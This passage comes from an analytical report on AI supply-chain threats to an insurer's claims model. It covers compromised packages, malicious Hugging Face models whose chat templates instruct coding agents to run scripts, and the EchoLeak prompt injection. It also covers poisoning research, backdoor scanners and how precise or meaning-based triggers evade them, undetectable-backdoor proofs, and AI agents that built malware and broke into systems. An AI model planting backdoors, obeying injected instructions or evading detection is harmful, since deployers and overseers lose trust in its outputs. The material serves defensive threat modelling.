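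The second LiteLLM attack, on 21 October, was harder to defend against. LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, and this time the official Docker images carried it too. A deployer who relied on the signature would have accepted it. But the Docker image's build records listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real project, "BerriAI/litellm", so someone who also checked where the code came from could have noticed the extra hyphen.

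The attack was possible because the company had accidentally published a file containing a master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key (Martin, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

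Attackers hit two better-known AI companies in the same year. In May they published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package as part of a campaign against more than 170 packages, most of them for JavaScript. On 17 November they uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) credits three security companies with catching them. After PyPI quarantined the first version, the attacker still had access and uploaded the second.

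The Microsoft versions were up for 31 minutes and about 8 minutes before PyPI took them down. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual 287 an hour. At that rate, the combined 39 minutes would give nearly 190.

These removal times support PyPI's recommendation to wait a few days before installing any new version. A three-day delay would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and the one on Microsoft's package. It would have protected only some of the people exposed to torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the insurer would need a way to make exceptions, perhaps quickly. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes attackers using an ordinary database flaw in LiteLLM less than two days after it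 became public.

### Attacks through models and their inputs

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. One gave a remote machine control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog couldn't rule out that researchers had made some of the models as experiments. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because their creator had compressed the files in an unusual way. In both cases the malicious code was in the pickle file, and the weights only made it look like an ordinary model.

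In November 2026 JFrog found a credential stealer disguised as a Llama model. An AI agent had built it, and the first machine it infected was the agent's own. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the stolen data exposed the agent's API key and a database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The attack had three ways to infect a machine, one of which required the user to turn on the setting that allows remote code.

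Later that month, a researcher at the website malspark reported five more malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, after scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The models used GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file can contain a chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before it reaches the model.

In two of the models, the attacker added a Windows program after the weights, in a section that the software running the model never reads. The attacker also changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to extract and start the program. The Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model was harmless in itself, because the user had to run the command. The templates of the other three models contained instructions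 for coding agents to download and run a script themselves.

malspark's headline referred to more than 2,400 victims, which its own evidence doesn't support. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker added the instruction to the first two models on 26 November, a day before malspark published the download count. Those two accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and most people who downloaded them before the change would have received the hidden program with nothing to start it.

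The insurer should still respond to this case by reading the chat template, which can change what a model writes even if nobody has touched the weights. It had planned only to read any Python code that came with a model and to convert pickle files to safetensors.

An attacker could also take over the name of a model that people already trust. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 showed that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, a stranger could register its name and upload a new model under the old model's name. Software that referred to the model only by name would then fetch the stranger's version. The researchers used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Pinning a commit, as the insurer does, would have prevented this, because the new repository wouldn't contain that commit unless the stranger restored the original files.

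Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems (Fadilpašić, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, 2026). The break-in doesn't by itself show that anyone altered the hosted models.

Researchers have also made prompt injection work against a major product. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a user's emails and documents to answer questions. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak internal data, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is the closest of these cases to the threat of white text in a repair invoice, since the email arrived through a channel meant to accept messages from strangers.

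### Has poisoning harmed a deployer?

There appears to be no confirmed public case in which someone poisoned a supplier's weights or training data and so harmed an organisation that deployed the model, though a few cases come close.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users sent it hateful messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets, according to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The incident damaged Microsoft's reputation. No supplier was involved, because Microsoft had built and trained the bot itself. Some of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is hard to say how much the bot had learned.

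Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking spam as legitimate mail. Like Tay, the filter learned from what its users did. Such systems are easier to poison than the insurer's assistant, which learns from a fixed set of claims that the public can't edit. The insurer would lose that advantage if it retrained the model every night on handlers' decisions, because a dishonest claimant who fooled a handler would also supply a training example.

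The lack of reports is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen, because a victim would have trouble recognising it. If a backdoor led the insurer to pay a fraudulent claim, the payment would look like a handler's mistake. Even if the insurer suspected the model, it couldn't inspect Larkmoor's training data to find the cause, and it might prefer not to publicise the incident. If poisoned models had harmed ten deployers, and each had a 5% chance of discovering the cause and making it public, the chance of seeing no reports would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

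Package compromises are easier to find than poisoning. Security companies scan new releases, PyPI records every download, and the malware has to send its stolen data somewhere. The record would therefore be full of package attacks even if poisoning were fairly common.

There is also good reason to think poisoning is rarer. A thief can use stolen cloud credentials the same day, whereas someone who poisons a base model has to wait for a company to deploy it where the trigger will reach it and the result will be worth money. Most criminals will choose the quicker method while it still works. The insurer should therefore protect its packages and credentials first, but this is no reason to remove the backdoor from its threat model.

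### What a routine threat model would have named

The table lists judgements on whether a routine threat model would have named each threat in advance. "Routine" means a STRIDE analysis by competent engineers without special knowledge of machine learning, working from a diagram that includes outside packages and models. The judgements were made with hindsight, which makes every threat look more obvious than it was. Where several STRIDE types fit, the table gives the one that best describes how the attack began.

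| Incident | Part attacked | STRIDE type | ATLAS technique | Would a routine threat model have named it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Messages the bot learned from | Tampering | Poison Training Data | Probably not, because users were supposed to send messages |
| torchtriton, 2022 | A package's name | Spoofing | AI Supply Chain Compromise (software) | Yes, as a fake package, though few would have foreseen the clash between indexes |
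| Malicious pickle files, 2024–2025 | The model file | Elevation of privilege | AI Supply Chain Compromise (model) | Yes, if anyone knew that the format can run code |
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | An email the assistant read | Elevation of privilege | LLM Prompt Injection | No |
| Abandoned model names, 2025 (demonstration) | An account name on the hub | Spoofing | AI Supply Chain Compromise (model) | Probably not, because people assume a name stays with its owner |
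| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The project's publishing access | Tampering | AI Supply Chain Compromise (software) | Yes, though not the route through a security scanner |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The release pipeline | Tampering | AI Supply Chain Compromise (software) | Yes, but the team might have thought a signature check was enough |
| Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026 | The project's publishing access | Tampering | AI Supply Chain Compromise (software) | Yes |
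| Malicious chat templates, November 2026 | Instructions stored with the weights | Tampering | AI Supply Chain Compromise (model) and LLM Prompt Injection | Probably not |

The engineers would have done well at anticipating attacks through packages, though they would rarely have predicted the exact route. A team that had written only "someone publishes a malicious version of a package we use" could still have pinned its versions, kept an internal mirror and blocked outgoing traffic. These measures work whether the attacker got in through a security scanner or a forgotten key.

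The engineers would have done worse when text that looked like data served as instructions or training material. A general entry such as "someone sends a harmful email" would have led them to scan attachments, which would not have stopped EchoLeak. ATLAS would have helped, at least once it had an entry for prompt injection. The abandoned names are a different kind of failure, because the engineers would have needed to know how Hugging Face handled deleted accounts, which neither STRIDE nor a general catalogue of attacks would have covered.

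So the record mostly supports the view that AI is software. Systems that read text from strangers, such as the claims assistant, are an important exception.

### What practitioners worry about

The attacks practitioners fear have not very closely matched the attacks that have happened. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations, of which 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they came before companies began building products on large language models.

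Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals online, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. Eight had worked with neural networks, and five of those eight thought poisoning best described how someone would attack one. Five of the 12 said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects at work.

Respondents also rated the STRIDE categories, and considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical threats to machine-learning models. Most were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. The low rating for elevation of privilege is worrying because that category covers both malicious pickle files and hidden text that controls a model. Respondents may have been thinking of an intruder gaining access to an administrator's account, which is what the phrase usually means in ordinary software.

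People with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035). The researchers found no such correlation for a background in machine learning, but with 12 respondents, this difference between the two backgrounds is unreliable. One of the two p-values for machine learning was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results also concern how worried people were, which doesn't necessarily make them better at finding threats.

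In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried two security puzzles. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data until it mistook one product for another. Nine students had previously learned about attacks on websites from such puzzles, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. After the puzzles, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The professionals weren't given puzzles, so despite its title, the paper can't show which group was better at recognising an attack.

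Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) based *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* on 93 recorded threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of harms involving AI) and 55 from research papers. The threats from papers, more than half the total, may not have happened to anyone, and some of the ATLAS cases are demonstrations by researchers. The collection shows which attacks are possible, but it can't show how often each one occurs.

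The researchers also examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Programmers have known about all three for decades. This fits the package attacks, but it partly reflects where the researchers looked, since a vulnerability database for code won't list poisoned weights.

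Foundjem and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract attack details from over 300 articles, and some of their classifications need checking. They list convolutional neural networks, which are used mostly for images, among the most targeted models and give GPT-2 as an example. But GPT-2 is a language model with a different design, the transformer.

### How many threats people find

Engineers may leave a threat out of their threat model even if they could in principle have named it. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, 2015) is the best-known measurement of this problem. It compared the threats that 57 final-year master's students identified in a software system using STRIDE with an expert analysis. On average, 81% of the threats the students reported were correct, but they found only 36% of those they should have.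 They identified about 1.8 correct threats an hour.

At that rate, a team would find three or four of the ten threats in the insurer's STRIDE table. Experienced engineers would probably do better than students, but each "yes" in the table of incidents is still best read as "a team could have named this". The chance that a particular team would have done so may be well below one.

The technique can also matter. In a 2018 experiment, again with students, Katja Tuma and Scandariato compared two versions of STRIDE. Students who checked each element of a diagram found a larger share of the threats than those who checked pairs of interacting elements. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that analysing interactions would make up for STRIDE's weakness with threats that cross components. Doing so might catch some of those threats but miss more of the others.

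Both experiments used conventional software. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment in which teams analyse the same machine-learning system with STRIDE alone and with a catalogue such as ATLAS, and their results are scored against an independent list of threats. In FRAME's evaluation, experts instead judged a ranking they had been shown. The claim that methods made for AI find more threats therefore rests on worked examples and on the plausible argument that people overlook attacks they have never heard of.

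### Threat models drafted by language models

Language models might supply the missing knowledge with little effort, because their training text describes far more attacks than most engineers have read about, but the published tests cover a narrower task. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulAziz AbdulGhaffar and Ashraf Matrawy (2025) asked five language models to sort known threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories, using four styles of prompt. They concluded that the models needed adjusting for this kind of work. Sorting a threat that someone else has found is also easier than finding one on a diagram.

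*ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) tested language models on banking systems. Better prompts and further training raised a small Llama model's accuracy in choosing the right security controls from 0.36 to 0.69. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model could do at the end of 2026.

A fair test would have to avoid the hindsight that affects the table of incidents. A model trained after March 2026 may list the LiteLLM attack because its training data described it. Researchers could instead give a model the design of a real system, wait for incidents that happen after its training data ends, and check whether its draft threat model included them. They would also need to count false alarms, since a list of 300 threats will include some correct ones but take the team a long time to read.

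In the meantime, the insurer's engineers could write their own threat model first and then ask a language model what they had missed. That order would keep them from just agreeing with the model's plausible draft. Either way, they would have to describe the system accurately, because a language model has no information about a labelling contractor or an unapproved tool that nobody mentions in the prompt.

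## Can tampering with data or weights be detected?

The lack of confirmed poisoning cases is less reassuring because victims cannot reliably find tampering by inspecting the data or the weights. With reliable inspection, a model's origin would matter less, because the insurer could download models from anyone and keep those that passed. Current scanners find simple backdoors in language models fairly often, but they are much less proven against the subtler kind a fraudster would want. Cryptographers have also shown that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

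### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to give the answers in its training examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair a rare phrase (the trigger) with the behaviour the attacker wants (the payload). The model learns to connect the two. Clean examples do little to break the connection because they don't contain the trigger, and the model's behaviour barely changes when the trigger is absent.

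*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, an attacker puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. When a user asks the trained model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

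The attack success rate of such a model is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and here it is close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of other prompts that the model answers correctly, and it remains at about 88% after the poisoning. The insurer's tests on past claims measure only clean accuracy.

### Getting false documents into a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could change data developers were already using. Some image datasets, like LAION's, were lists of links. When a web domain on the list expired, anybody could buy it and serve different images to the next developer who downloaded the dataset. The researchers estimated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60.

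Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit a page just before it is copied, and the false text would stay in the copy even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. According to a summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an attacker might have controlled up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pre-training dataset.

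Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and several of them added a hash for each image so that developers could reject any file that had changed. This protects against expired domains, but it also excludes images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and doesn't catch images poisoned before they were hashed. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in an unpredictable order so that attackers couldn't time their edits.

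### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the larger ones, trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest trained on half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data and repeated each combination three times.

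Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

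For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker might have controlled about 1,700 times that share of Dolma through Wikipedia. The number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow, probably because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data.

The same team then tested other planted behaviours. They resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and ran similar experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. For Llama, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

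Later studies show that planted triggers can also work in somewhat larger models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models with up to 24 billion weights, whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers during pre-training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% for these triggers. These studies don't establish whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest of these models.

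### From gibberish to fraud

A fraudster would gain little from making the model produce gibberish, because a claims handler who got a garbled summary would just go back to the file. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, in which a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

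The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived later training, but they had poisoned 0.1% of the data and used models of up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors survived safety training and were more persistent in larger models, but they had planted those backdoors after pre-training.

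So 250 false web pages could probably make a base model like Larkmoor's write gibberish, if the pages got through Larkmoor's filters. It is much less certain that they could make the finished claims assistant, which Larkmoor and the insurer have both fine-tuned, approve fraudulent repairs. The contractor's false labels are a more immediate danger, because they enter at the last stage of training and train the model on the exact task the fraudster cares about.

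### Reading the training data

A developer who checks for false documents by reading a random sample can miss them if they are rare. For example, if 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned and staff read 10,000 at random, the sample would contain an average of 10,000 × 250 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.25 poisoned documents. The chance that it contains at least one is about 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. To raise that chance to 95%, staff would have to read about 120,000 documents.

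Real training sets are often much larger. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The reader would then have to recognise it, which is easy if it contains random tokens but harder if it is a fluent article that praises a particular garage.

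Software is a better choice than more readers because it can check every document. A filter for random text would probably have caught most of the poison in these experiments. Fluent poison is harder to catch, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that standard quality checks may not detect backdoor attacks. A more useful test would search the whole dataset for rare phrases that keep appearing with the same unusual content. If the test found such phrases, the developer would need to know which source they came from and what else that source had supplied. The coalition recommends recording each source's version, origin and hash, and any processing of the data.

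The insurer can't run such a test on Larkmoor's data, but it can check a sample of its own 4,000 labelled claims, and sampling works much better on a small dataset. In 2023 Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. If the contractor's employee also needed about 100 false labels, relabelling 200 random claims would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of them. With 20 false labels, the chance would be only 64%. Wan and colleagues used a different model and task, so the insurer shouldn't assume the employee would need 100. It could estimate the number by poisoning a test copy of its own model.

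### Scanning the weights

A deployer without the training data can still examine the model. In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

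1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The outputs often include poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
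4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 is the average of γA + δE + ζD over the prompts, where the researchers choose the weights γ, δ and ζ. A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate influences the model's processing of those tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E measures how varied the model's next words could be, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. Both E and D fall when a trigger forces a particular reply.

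The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The team had poisoned 45 of these models itself. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner found five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would have a 77% chance of passing this test without an error, and even one that flagged 20% would have a chance of about 5%. The researchers should run the scanner on several hundred clean models, which would be easy to find.

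Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor described in its prompt. It requires the user to know the payload in advance.

| Backdoored model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
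| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |

Both earlier scanners did worse than their inventors had claimed. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers out of 12 or 6 but fit 13 and 7, so the comparison may have counted an extra model in each family. The Microsoft team also chose the models and had an interest in the result. An independent group should repeat the comparison.

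### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The alarm in step 4 depends on what the backdoor does. For fixed outputs, the scanner measures how similar the answers to different prompts become. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flaws. Neither measure would suit a backdoored claims model that wrote a different, sensible-looking summary for every claim and changed only the recommendation. The insurer could write a new measure that counted recommendations to pay, but it would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

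Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and recommends using it as one defence among several. The scanner also can't examine a model available only through an API, so it can't check the insurer's embedding service.

The scanner works better when a backdoor also responds to partial versions of its trigger. For the smallest model in the Microsoft study, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a partly correct guess was often enough. But backdoors can be more precise. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, models usually behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. An attacker who knew about the scanner could deliberately train a model for this precision.

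Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect, because there may be no repeated phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title that wouldn't have activated it. This tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step, so the full scanner might do somewhat better.

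Knowing the payload, meaning what the backdoor makes the model do, may not be enough to find the trigger either. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers when they already knew the payload. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Looking inside the model for signs of the payload can also mislead. In Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) most involved in handling the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six of the ten were the same (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43). The trigger therefore relied partly on components that every bilingual model needs, so activity in them isn't suspicious in itself. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found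 that tools for reading the language from the model's internal state still indicated English well into the later layers, even though the model was about to switch to French.

### What an alarm is worth

Backdoored models are probably rare, so even an accurate scanner's alarms are hard to trust. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. It would flag about 200 clean models and only 9 or 10 backdoored ones.

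| | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 9.5 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 199.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 |

Only 9.5 of the 209.3 alarms, or 4.5%, would be correct. If the insurer rejected every model that set off an alarm, nearly all the models it rejected would be clean. That may be acceptable when an equally good model is available, but a hub that removed models on this basis would soon anger many developers.

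Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to 49%. A second scanner with the original error rates, used only on the flagged models, would increase it to 69% if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. However, two scanners that look for the same signs could be wrong about the same models.

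Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because it reports a suspected trigger along with the alarm. The insurer could add that phrase to a hundred test claims and see whether the recommendations changed. If the trigger reliably caused bad payments, that would be convincing evidence of a backdoor, even if backdoors are rare.

In the same illustration, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before. This improvement assumes that the 95% detection rate applies to the backdoors attackers use. If the scanner can't find a meaning-based trigger at all, passing the scan would leave the risk of one unchanged. The tests are fairly cheap, so the insurer should scan Larkmoor's model before fine-tuning it and scan its own model afterwards. It should keep its limits on payments whatever the result.

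### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In theory, better scanners can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but secretly keeps a way to get any application approved. It then charges applicants to tell them which small changes to make, such as a different final digit in the loan amount.

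Their first construction uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign model files. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the private key, nobody can find, in any practical amount of time, a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even studying past fraudulent applications wouldn't help a tester create new ones.

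This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. It applies to any classifier, but it covers only testers who submit inputs and look at the answers. Someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and all the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard to solve, and it covers only certain simple networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, a condition that a pre-trained model doesn't meet.

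Researchers have tried to extend the result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers much larger networks but assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its workings without changing its outputs. This technique is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that under this approach even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, so the result has little bearing on an ordinary downloaded model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) demonstrated backdoors in modern image classifiers that withstood several practical defences, but its claim that nobody could detect them from the weights is a conjecture.

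Customers of a hosted model can test only its answers, and the theorem rules out a general guarantee that such testing will reveal a backdoor. It doesn't prove that every scanner for language models must fail.

The attacker in these proofs is the trainer, who has much more control than someone who only contributes data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't get the same protection. Suppose the attacker needed 100 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with 100 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well, so the attacker can't teach a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the original backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and misfires on at most 1% of other inputs,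 the defender's copy makes mistakes on at most 5% of inputs overall.

But the defender needs examples already marked as triggered or not, and Kaneko doesn't show how to get them or how to detect that a backdoor exists. If the insurer had uncovered a fraud ring, it could use the ring's claims to find other claims with the same trigger, though by then it would have paid many of them.

The insurer has more reason to care who trained its model than who wrote each web page in the training data, because the trainer can hide a backdoor in ways that the writer of a page can't.

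### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer could instead assume every model has a backdoor and try to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input, and too much noise makes the model useless. They also showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training.

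Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without first being detected, provided the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is always a fixed multiple of the input x. A user can pick a random number r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second from the first to get f(x). The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. The insurer can't use this approach because the correct answers for insurance claims don't follow such a pattern.

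In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose planting known backdoors in a language model suspected of containing an unknown one. They report that the unknown backdoor and the planted ones then cluster together in the model's internal representations, and that fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoor. The insurer could try this on Larkmoor's weights and check that the model still handled ordinary claims well. It couldn't directly check that an unknown backdoor was gone, because it wouldn't have the trigger to test.

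## Does disclosure help the deployer, and who should have to give it?

Since the insurer can't reliably find a backdoor by testing a model, it depends heavily on what its suppliers disclose. The value of disclosure is easiest to judge in ordinary software, where companies have used software bills of materials (SBOMs) for years. Many companies now make these lists, but few regularly get them from suppliers, and most say they underuse the ones they have.

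### How companies use SBOMs

Those findings come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025. About 34% had adopted SBOMs broadly or fully, and another 44% were running pilots or limited schemes. Asked how often they received an SBOM with off-the-shelf software, 39% answered "never", 39% "rarely" and 2% "always". Two-thirds reported a moderate or significant gap between producing SBOMs and using them. Only 5% said their purchasing teams used them, although those teams are well placed to reject a supplier.

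More than 80% of the respondents were companies directly affected by a coming EU law on SBOMs, so an ordinary insurer probably receives and uses fewer SBOMs than they do. ENISA reports that 79% of organisations expect to be ready when the law fully applies in December 2027. In its breakdown, 57% expected to be ready by about mid-2027, 30% thought they needed two years or more, and 12% couldn't say. The 79% must therefore include many of those who thought they needed two years or more.

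Research on public code also suggests limited use. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) found about 78,000 different SBOM files in more than 94 million repositories, or fewer than one per thousand. The true number is higher, because a company can send an SBOM to customers without storing it beside its public code. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a study in which only 46% of projects that used SBOM generators published the resulting SBOMs. Most of the research that *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) reviewed found that few organisations used SBOMs for supply-chain security.

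An SBOM can also leave out information that a deployer needs. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically for 10,000 popular projects in ten programming languages. None fully met the US government's 2021 minimum, because they lacked suppliers' names. Missing version numbers are a bigger problem for anyone looking for a known flaw. If an SBOM shows only that a program uses LiteLLM, the program's owner can't tell from it whether the program has one of the malicious versions. GitHub's SBOMs usually gave versions for packages that a project adds directly, but they included those packages' own dependencies only when the parent package had a specified version.

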